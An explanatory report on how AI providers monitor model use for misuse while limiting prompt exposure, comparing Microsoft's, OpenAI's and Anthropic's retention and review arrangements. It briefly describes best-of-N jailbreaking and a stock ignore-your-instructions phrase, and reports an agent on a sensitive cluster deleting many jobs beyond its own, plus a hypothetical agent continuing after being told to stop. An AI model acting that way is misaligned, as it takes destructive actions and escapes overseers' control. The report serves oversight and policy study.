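# Privacy-preserving techniques for monitoring AI model usage for misuse

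## How AI providers look for misuse and what the prompts expose

Misuse monitoring means looking for uses of an AI model that break the provider's rules or the law. The provider is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. People use the model through a chat window or through their own software, which connects to it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request contains a prompt (the user's text, plus any images or files), and the model returns a response.

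Some of those requests come from criminals and spies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included hacking, fraud, covert propaganda, surveillance of dissidents, biological misuse and weapons development.

To catch people who misuse their models, AI providers usually keep prompts for a while and have software, and sometimes staff, read them. The stored prompts include everyone else's as well. Privacy-preserving monitoring is a family of techniques for finding dangerous use while showing fewer prompts to fewer people. Several are older than chatbots and come from tasks such as warning people about phishing sites without recording every page they visit.

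### One request through the system

Microsoft publishes a step-by-step account of how it monitors for abuse of the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud service, Azure. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort content into categories, scan each prompt and response and assign a severity level to harmful content, such as hate, sexual content and violence. This filtering doesn't require storing the text, and Microsoft says it stores no prompts or responses for it.

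A second layer of software tracks the customer's behaviour over time, scoring how often harmful content turns up, how severe it is and whether the conduct looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to talk a model out of its safety rules) raise the score. A bad pattern, or a flag from the classifiers, can trigger a review of a sample of the customer's prompts and responses.

By default, Microsoft uses another AI model as the reviewer, and the monitoring system does not store what that model processes. People review prompts and responses when the model is unavailable or not confident enough, and Microsoft stores prompts and responses for this purpose. An authorised employee opens individual entries by request number, from a secured workstation, after a manager approves access for that occasion. If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets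 a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

In this design, the archive exists mainly for the human reviewers, and much of the automated checking can run on text as it passes through. Under Microsoft's opt-out, for example, customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring" are exempt from both storage and human review, but software may still examine their prompts on arrival. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review but doesn't say by how much. It may also ask a customer whose traffic suggests misuse to accept human review again. Microsoft limits the opt-out to customers that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme.

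By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs the data to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' outputs. Some business customers can get zero data retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI commits not to store prompts and responses once it has processed a request. These customers are then responsible for keeping their own users within the rules.

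ZDR has deliberate exceptions. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review regardless of the customer's settings. The company also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models. Some of the strongest models on the market now require 30-day retention. Newer options allow automated monitoring to continue on content that employees ordinarily cannot see.

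OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar process for ChatGPT, its consumer product. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff assess it along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user, who may appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

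Referrals to law enforcement are no longer rare. OpenAI made over 200 in Q3 2026, but gave no breakdown by country or type of threat and no count of arrests (Rijo, 2026). In support of its referrals, OpenAI cited the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer argues that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

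### What a monitor has to see

The amount of privacy a monitor can preserve depends on what it is looking for. Dangerous use falls into five kinds, based on how much of the traffic a monitor must see to detect it.

A blocklist is a list of strings already identified as dangerous, such as phishing addresses or leaked passwords. If "secure-bank-login.example" is on the list, any prompt containing that address is a match, regardless of the rest of its text. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery. In an example from Microsoft, a chatbot receives a stock phrase telling it to ignore its instructions. The security team then adds the phrase to a blocklist, and the filter stops later prompts that contain it.

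Blocklists often store hashes instead of the items themselves. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" always gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Because identical items have identical hashes, two organisations can check for matches without sending each other the originals. Hashes are useless for judging meaning, however, because a paraphrase has a hash unrelated to that of the original sentence.

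**The meaning of one conversation.** OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes users who try to coax a model into writing fictional stories that sexualise children. No list could contain every such request in advance, so OpenAI relies on classifiers that take account of context. Human experts look only after a classifier has flagged something.

Judging meaning produces false positives, harmless items that the monitor flags as misuse. A nurse who asks what dose of a common painkiller is fatal may be flagged just as a poisoner would be. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier for abusive images would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If so, at least about 48 of every 100 images the existing tool flags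 are not abusive. Under the standard system, a false positive is also a privacy loss, because a flag can put an innocent person's material in front of a reviewer.

A user's messages may each look harmless but be alarming together. OpenAI notes that some risks of violence become clear only across a long conversation or several conversations. Microsoft's scoring of repeated jailbreak attempts rests on the same idea. This kind of monitoring requires storing either the full text or just a running score. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* lists the storage of large volumes of query logs among the technique's drawbacks. It also warns that a baseline of "normal" use may leave out legitimate customers who behave unusually.

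To find a pattern across accounts, the monitor must connect users who have given no sign of knowing one another. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of accounts that ran social media personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The accounts' requests to ChatGPT included ordinary office tasks, such as extracting usernames, removing hyperlinks and formatting data for worksheets. Anthropic found several clusters of data thieves, each with its own tools and working habits, and only after comparing their methods and aims did it treat them as one operation, linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters.

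Sometimes the decisive evidence lies outside the AI service. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described institute in Israel whose website carried copied academic work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside partners, open sources and the company's own detection tools as starting points for its investigations. Limiting the exposure of prompts does not affect the outside leads, but it may leave an investigator who follows one with no stored prompts to review.

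Misuse can be spread across several companies' models, so that each provider sees only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use several AI models, and the 2026 report of the same title adds that they may use different models at different points in an operation. Stolen credentials make misuse harder still to trace. In one of Anthropic's cases, the attackers stole a victim's API key, which identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Companies already share some warnings. OpenAI, for example, has joined Lantern, a programme in which platforms share signals about child sexual exploitation.

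A check for a known string can run on a single prompt without storing anything. Every kind of check after the second needs some record kept after the request ends, and the last two need someone to combine records belonging to different customers or different firms.

### Who might obtain a prompt

People tell chatbots things that they would otherwise tell a professional. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI chief executive Altman (2025) argues that these conversations deserve the same protection as those with a doctor or a lawyer. He makes an exception for automated monitoring of serious misuse, with human review of the most critical risks. Businesses also risk exposing secrets such as source code, contracts and unannounced products. AI tools are also gaining access to more kinds of data. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdalla (2026) reports a warning from Matt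 O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, that tools connected to email or a browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials.

The provider's own staff have the most direct access to prompts. Microsoft and OpenAI both restrict who may open a flagged prompt, but customers have little way to check this. An Azure customer with storage switched off can confirm that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false", but must trust Microsoft to report it accurately.

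Intruders could also steal stored prompts, and a single breach can expose many clients. According to Anthropic's account of the ShinyHunters affiliates, the thieves extracted data belonging to roughly 200 customer organisations from one software provider. The case did not involve an AI provider's logs, but those logs also hold many clients' secrets in one place.

Courts have begun to treat AI chats as evidence. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) reports that a New York federal court ordered a man facing securities fraud charges to hand over legal defence notes he had drafted with Anthropic's Claude in February 2026. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* survey that found at least 12 US cases in two years involving chatbot histories. A provider's deletion policy only partly protects users, because a court can also order them to produce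 any copies they have kept.

Governments can also request user data directly from the provider. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests. These are small numbers for a service of ChatGPT's size. Most such requests begin with a known suspect, but Abdalla also discusses "reverse searches", in which investigators start from a prompt and ask the company who typed it. In one US child safety case, a suspect shared his prompts with an undercover agent, and the government used them to seek his identity. Abdalla considers that request properly limited but the method open to abuse. What a government can get depends on whether the company has kept the data and can tie it to a person, so a retention period chosen for safety work also affects what police can obtain.

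### Three questions for every technique

A claim that some monitoring system is "private" can mean several different things, and three questions help to pull them apart.

- Who sees the text?
- Who learns of a match?
- Who chooses what counts as a match?

Under Azure's default settings, Microsoft's software processes all the text, and authorised employees can open a flagged part of it. Microsoft writes the rules, learns of any match, and tells the customer once it has confirmed abuse. At OpenAI, the police sometimes learn of a match too, and the Internet Watch Foundation supplies some of the entries on the list that content is checked against. The choice of entries deserves as much attention as the secrecy of the text, because a system that showed nobody the prompts could still report dissidents if someone put a banned slogan on the list.

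To run a model in the ordinary way, a provider needs the prompt in readable form. Encryption protects the prompt as it travels across the internet, but the provider's systems decrypt it on arrival so that the model can process it. Zero data retention (ZDR) changes only how long the provider keeps the text afterwards.

A private lookup can therefore hide a prompt from outside parties, but not from the company answering it. Suppose a provider wants to check whether a web address in a user's prompt is on a security firm's list of phishing sites. An ordinary lookup would reveal the address to the firm. A private lookup would give the provider the answer without revealing the address, though the provider would still have the full prompt. Similarly, a suitable protocol could give a regulator a count of the users who submitted a certain item without revealing their prompts. Hiding the text from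 the provider as well would require running the model where the provider cannot look, such as on the user's device or in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the machine's operator.

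## The case for keeping prompts and reviewing them

A provider that deletes each prompt after answering it can still check the prompt once, when it arrives. Anthropic argues that one check is not enough for its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. The company therefore wants to store prompts temporarily and let a few people read what the software flags. In June 2026 it made this a condition of using its newest models, even for customers whose contracts promised zero data retention (ZDR).

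### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Mythos 5, for a limited group of approved partners, and as Claude Fable 5, for general sale with extra safeguards, particularly against hacking and biological misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis for corporate buyers, explains that Fable 5 can block a request on those subjects and pass it to an older model. Anthropic said this would happen in under 5% of sessions.

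The storage rule took effect the same day. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps all prompts and responses for these models for 30 days, including those sent through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. People with consumer accounts saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule affected organisations with ZDR. Forrester told its clients that using the new models would void a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. A customer could limit the effect by using the new models in only one workspace and keeping ZDR in the others.

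Anthropic paired the rule with limits on its own staff's access to the stored conversations. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic also promised not to train new models on the text or use it for any purpose other than safety.

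Anthropic's systems automatically delete the text after 30 days unless they have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Flagged text can stay for up to two years under Anthropic's general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article adds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed the specific criteria it uses to judge something unsafe. Customers therefore can't work out in advance which of their prompts might be kept for two years and reach a reviewer.

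### What a single check misses

One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A filter that discards each request after checking it cannot detect the repetition. However, a running score of refused requests, like Microsoft's, would also reveal it without storing the text.

Keeping the text of conversations matters more when no single message looks bad enough to flag. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security engineer might ask these questions in an ordinary week, so a filter would be unlikely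 to flag either conversation. If the provider had saved only the filter's verdicts, it would have two clean results and no way to tell that the conversations were related. A monitor with access to both texts could detect that the questions fit together as preparation for a break-in.

Houze was presenting OpenAI's alternative to Anthropic's rule, so the two companies agree on the problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for ZDR customers assess each interaction individually. It lists repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts and threats disguised as routine research among the risks that call for looking beyond a single interaction.

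The argument is stronger when credentials are stolen, because the customer is the victim. A thief with a company's API key sends requests under that company's name, and many of them may look like the company's ordinary work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes such thefts as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Recognising abnormal behaviour requires some record of what is normal for that customer. If the customer has zero data retention (ZDR), the provider deletes the thief's prompts along with the customer's own.

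According to a security blogger's reading of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says attackers have used compromised accounts or keys against customers' own systems, data, employees or clients, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is direct evidence for linking records, though it comes from the company defending the rule, and "several" is vague.

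Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes hacking, fraud and propaganda operations that ran on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The 30-day rule doesn't apply to those models, so the cases don't show how much misuse Anthropic would have missed on Fable 5 if it had honoured its ZDR contracts.

Keeping transcripts also lets a provider check for misuse after its filters fail. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to the blogger's account, Anthropic ran all the traffic from its human feedback vendors, outside firms whose workers rate the model's answers, without the filters that block dangerous biology content. The traffic included 133 million exchanges and involved about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it could later check them with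 a newer model. Excluding deliberate safety tests, that model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

Anthropic could not have done that check if it had stored nothing. But the case involved the company's own contractors rather than customers with ZDR, and a 30-day archive would have covered only the last month or so of an eleven-month gap. Making such a check reliable would require a much longer retention period than the one Anthropic asked its customers to accept.

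In a smaller incident in the same report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

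### Why a person should look

A bank might hire a consultant to test whether its staff fall for phishing. The consultant asks a model to draft a convincing fake email, and a classifier flags the request. Someone who reads the surrounding conversation may find the exercise plan and dismiss the alert within a minute. A provider with no reviewer has only the flag to act on, so it either cuts off an honest customer or learns to ignore that kind of alert.

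Anthropic says that even as automated review improves, human reviewers remain useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Forrester also lists reducing false positives among the stated purposes of the 30-day rule. Stored examples of harmless prompts that set off the filters could help Anthropic adjust those filters, so the model might refuse less of some customers' legitimate work.

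There is little public data on how often a second review changes the result. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, or roughly 3 for every 100 appeals. This ratio is weak evidence of how accurate the original flags were, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and Anthropic is judging its own decisions. It also covers only bans, while much of a reviewer's value would lie in dismissing alerts before anyone loses an account.

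Even if a human should review prompts, that person could work for either the AI company or its customer. Many of Anthropic's customers told the company that they wanted their own staff to do the reviewing. This works well when an API key is stolen, since a bank's security team, for example, knows better than Anthropic what the bank's consultants are doing, but it works badly if the customer itself is misusing the model.

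### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI opposes general storage for ZDR customers, but its Safety Retention terms let it store some of their content in particular cases. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must tell the customer in writing beforehand. OpenAI may then keep any content from that customer's use of the model that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and staff may read it. The customer's other content stays under the existing terms.

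Far fewer people lose privacy under this arrangement than under Anthropic's rule, which covers every prompt from every customer of the model unless Anthropic grants an exception. The drawback is that OpenAI keeps nothing until it suspects a customer, and then keeps only what a classifier has flagged. In Houze's example, both conversations look innocent, so Safety Retention would probably keep neither.

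The written notice also has mixed effects. If someone is using a stolen key, the notice goes to the rightful owner, who may then discover the theft, but if the customer is the culprit, the notice warns them.

Hospitals and other customers with a healthcare agreement are still allowed to process patients' health information under Safety Retention, even though OpenAI may store some of the content. A reviewer who opens a flagged prompt could therefore see a patient's records.

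### Customers who could not accept the terms

In its August 2026 risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company saw real risks to its commercial success, especially if competitors did not do the same, but considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

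The competitors didn't follow. Within a week OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models, and said that mandatory storage conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. The *Wall Street Journal* saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The split weakens the safety argument as well as the business one, because anyone who wants to avoid storage can try to qualify for ZDR with a provider that still offers it.

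For regulated firms, the difficulty is often legal or contractual rather than a lack of trust. Anthropic reports that when a company lets another party hold its data, it has to notify its own clients and update its agreements with them. Rules may also restrict who can see legally privileged documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, so even a careful Anthropic reviewer whose access is closely logged may have no right to read them. The Next Web adds that provider-held logs are awkward to approve under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and under separate rules for health and financial records.

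There is less public evidence about particular customers than talk of a backlash might suggest. The best-known case is Microsoft. On 10 June 2026, the day after the launch, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention terms. Their concerns centred on customer data and confidential information. Microsoft did not reject the model outright. It was selling the same model to its own customers at the time, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

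The second named case is the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning. It keeps some questions secret because a model that had seen them in training could score well without reasoning. ARC Prize requires a ZDR agreement from every provider whose models it tests. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that ARC Prize therefore declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 but said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. ARC Prize may have since reversed that decision, because The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* later compared Fable 5 with newer models on an ARC Prize benchmark.

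In its comparison of the two policies, DeepLearning.AI says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but it names only ARC Prize. Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence that the objections were widespread. It consulted more than 100 customers about a replacement, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the world economy, and acknowledged that many of the firms it worked with had difficulty using models with data retention.

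### Thieves and courts

Some objections would remain even if every Anthropic reviewer behaved perfectly. For example, DeepLearning.AI raises the risk of a breach, though it doesn't cite any theft of such logs.

Anthropic's statements about its defences give some idea of the danger. According to the blogger's account of the August risk report, the company says that the protections around its model weights (the files that make up the model) are designed to stop criminal gangs, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments with previously unknown hacking methods. Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer currently meets that higher standard. Customers' prompts are probably no better protected than the weights, which are among the company's most valuable assets.

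Forrester also raises a concern about government access, noting that the rule arrived alongside a White House order with a similar 30-day window. But as Forrester describes it, the order deals with companies voluntarily sharing new models before release, not with handing over customers' prompts.

Court orders are a better-documented risk. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. Days later the court refused OpenAI's request to reconsider or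 narrow the order, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* recounts.

OpenAI normally removed deleted chats and API content within 30 days, the same period that Anthropic later chose. The order required OpenAI to keep them indefinitely. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists those affected as users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without ZDR. The company called the demand a "sweeping and unnecessary" overreach and appealed the order.

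The order did not affect customers with ZDR because OpenAI had no text of theirs to preserve. OpenAI does store ChatGPT Enterprise customers' conversations, and those customers needed the court to clarify at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded them.

OpenAI and the news organisations agreed to end the order, and Wang approved the change on 9 October 2025. OpenAI no longer had to preserve chats deleted from 26 September onwards. It still had to keep what it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts that the *Times* had flagged. Willison (2025) highlighted this exception while calling the news a relief.

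In October 2025 OpenAI said that a small, audited legal and security team held the remaining data, from April to September of that year, and that it was not sharing the data at the time with the *Times*, the court or anyone else. But people who had deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 could no longer rely on OpenAI's promise to delete it within 30 days. Anthropic's rule has the same exception for legal duties, so a similar order could also make it keep deleted chats for longer than 30 days.

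### The rule after September 2026

Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement at the start of September 2026, when it launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, and offered ZDR to eligible customers until the system was ready. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pressure from business customers.

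Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, still requires at least 30 days' storage by default, so the word "drops" in that headline goes too far. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list on 9 November 2026. Eligible organisations may use the ZDR option with the three Fable models, but not the Mythos versions, and only for their own internal business applications. Companies that build products on Claude can offer ZDR to their customers in some cases, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

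Anthropic or a cloud provider contacts organisations that qualify, and others can apply. Everyone else still has to accept the storage or use a different model, as in June. Organisations with ZDR remain subject to Anthropic's usage rules and to the classifiers that check each request as it arrives. Anthropic describes the arrangement as temporary and may change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

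## The case for automated review without human access

Many customers who objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule were willing to let software check their prompts, but they didn't want another company to store the text or its employees to be able to open it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each since designed a monitoring system to address these objections. Software still compares requests over time, but the customer can hold the stored prompts, and the provider's staff ordinarily don't read them.

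### Why a software reader might be acceptable

A provider's computers already process every prompt in readable form, so a second program that scans the same text for signs of an attack and sends out only a short alert seems to add little exposure.

Suppose a law firm uses a model to summarise documents for a client's merger. If a reviewer at the AI company opens one of them, an outsider learns of an unannounced deal, and the firm may have broken its duty to the client. A program can scan the same document without revealing the deal to anyone, as long as it raises no alert.

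Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Tetali argues that safety doesn't require broad visibility into users' data, and that strong safeguards don't have to make human access routine.

Nobody in this camp claims that the monitor can work without stored records. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote that "anomalous activity is much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour", as quoted in The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. He added that Anthropic and OpenAI had arrived at the same solution. The disagreement with Anthropic's June rule is therefore about who keeps the records and who can open them.

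OpenAI gives another reason that doesn't involve a malicious user. An AI agent can go wrong partway through a long task, for example by continuing after someone tells it to stop. A monitor that checks one exchange at a time might detect only an ordinary step.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 and began introducing it to API customers in phases on 22 September. It is meant for business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) and, as The Next Web points out, doesn't cover ChatGPT's consumer plans.

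Customers who use it must set up storage of their own and meet further technical requirements. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by an AI consultancy, explains the process using OpenAI's implementation guide. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives the following sequence:

1. The customer sends a request, the model answers, and classifiers check the exchange, as they already do for ZDR customers.
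2. If a classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response.
3. The system writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the record.
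5. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives a safety signal, a short alert that gives the category and severity without the text that caused it. The customer receives the full alert.

The second step limits what the later ones can find. The system can compare the two innocent-looking conversations in Houze's example only if it has recorded both. Whether it records both depends on how readily the classifier refers an exchange and how many exchanges the sampling rule selects. Convective gives no figure for either.

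Sampling could pick up misuse that the classifier overlooked. It also means that the system stores some exchanges that gave no cause for suspicion.

A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) may be surprised that it has to store up to 30 days of its own AI conversations. Convective, which sells advice on these issues, considers the design careful but doubts that most compliance teams expect this from "zero retention". A hospital that had never kept its prompts would now need to decide who may open the records, protect them from intruders and cover them in its retention policy. A court could also order the hospital to hand them over.

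OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on the machine that handled it for up to 24 hours, even under ZDR. This storage is unrelated to misuse and lets OpenAI process repeated text faster.

#### Who holds the keys

According to Convective, if a customer turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the customer's keys. Yet its automated systems must still be able to read the records, since they compare them.

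A separate OpenAI product shows how both statements can be true. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains that the customer keeps a master key in its own cloud, where OpenAI never sees it. OpenAI encrypts the data with a second key, called a data key. The master key encrypts the data key, and OpenAI stores the encrypted data key beside the data. To read the data, OpenAI sends the encrypted data key to the customer's key service, which decrypts it and sends it back.

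Under this arrangement, OpenAI's software can decrypt the data only with the customer's approval, and the customer can log every access. Once the customer approves, the software has the data in readable form. If Private Safety Processing handles keys in a similar way, customer-held keys let the customer block access and perhaps record it, but the monitor still reads the text whenever the customer allows access.

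#### Alerts and appeals

OpenAI uses the safety signal to decide whether to act against the customer. Its staff don't receive the text even when the system has flagged it. The customer investigates using the information in its own systems, and can choose to share some of it with OpenAI to appeal, explain legitimate work or help investigate confirmed abuse.

Suppose a bank's security testers trigger a severe alert for hacking. OpenAI's reviewers no longer see the conversations automatically, but the bank's own staff can read them, recognise the alert as a false positive from an authorised test, and tell OpenAI. They might send the contract for the test without sharing the prompts. If OpenAI isn't satisfied, however, the bank may have to choose between disclosing more and risking its access to the model.

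In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research says the burden of investigation has moved rather than disappeared. He says OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case while the vendor holds the alert. This suits a large bank with a security team on duty at all hours, but a small company may receive the same alert and have nobody who can interpret it.

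Private Safety Processing also leaves OpenAI with little evidence when the customer is the attacker. Such a customer has no reason to share its prompts, so OpenAI must decide from a category and a severity level. OpenAI can fall back on Safety Retention, which lets staff read flagged content. Private Safety Processing therefore reduces human access for most customers, but OpenAI can restore it for a suspect.

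OpenAI's exception for images of possible child sexual abuse also still applies, because US law requires providers to report such material.

### Private Retention on OpenAI's servers

OpenAI uses a similar name for an arrangement that divides control differently. Under "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", previously called "Eyes Off", OpenAI stores customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. It excludes the logs from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

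OpenAI can impose Private Retention by written notice, without a request from the customer. It can impose Safety Retention the same way, but the terms for Private Retention don't require a link to "severe risk activity". OpenAI says in its documentation for one part of the API that it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, much as it does in the version with customer-held storage.

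In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option to store content on its own servers under keys that only the customer controls. In the terms for Private Retention, OpenAI promises encryption but doesn't say who holds the keys. The exception for legally required review suggests that OpenAI can decrypt the logs when it must.

Where the records are stored matters most when someone outside the company wants them. An order like the one in the *New York Times* case could require OpenAI to preserve logs on its own servers. If customers stored the text themselves, OpenAI would have only an index and the alerts.

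Private Retention also covers less of the API than ZDR. OpenAI lists only three functions as eligible, all of which take a prompt and return the model's answer. Image generation and speech tools can qualify for ZDR but not for Private Retention.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, was one of the customers Anthropic consulted. Eight of the center's members worked with Anthropic on who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review may access, and when, if ever, a person may look at the data.

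In this design, records of the customer's activity can go to the customer's own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. Flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff handle them.

Munish Kumar Sharma, security chief at Wells Fargo, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Sharma's endorsement also appears in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

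Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate protections, and a company has to turn on each one it wants. A company that chose its own storage but not fully automated review would presumably still be subject to Anthropic's ordinary human review. Its staff therefore can't tell from the product's name whether Anthropic may read their prompts.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, and says that none of the options changes the model's behaviour, prices or usage limits. Customers pay their cloud provider for storing, reading and writing the records, and for moving data out.

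It isn't clear how long customers must keep the records. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* gives 30 days, the same as the June rule, but The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers will apply their own retention policies. If a customer could delete everything after a day, the monitor would have little to compare, so the retention period affects detection as well as privacy.

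Anthropic also does not say in its announcement what it learns from a flag. OpenAI says it receives the category and severity. Anthropic says flags go to the customer, so if the customer is the one misusing the model, Anthropic may learn nothing.

#### How far the rollout has got

Anthropic hoped to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026. The sign-up form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout to eligible customers and says that applying doesn't guarantee access. In late November, Anthropic's page about the models concerned still described the system in the future tense.

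Eligible customers have zero data retention (ZDR) until the system is ready, but on at least one platform it has an end date. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, part of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation for its European sovereign cloud, states that eligible users of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have ZDR through 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic with those models for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS still describes customer-held keys and storage as plans. If they aren't ready by January, these customers will again be subject to the kind of rule they objected to in June.

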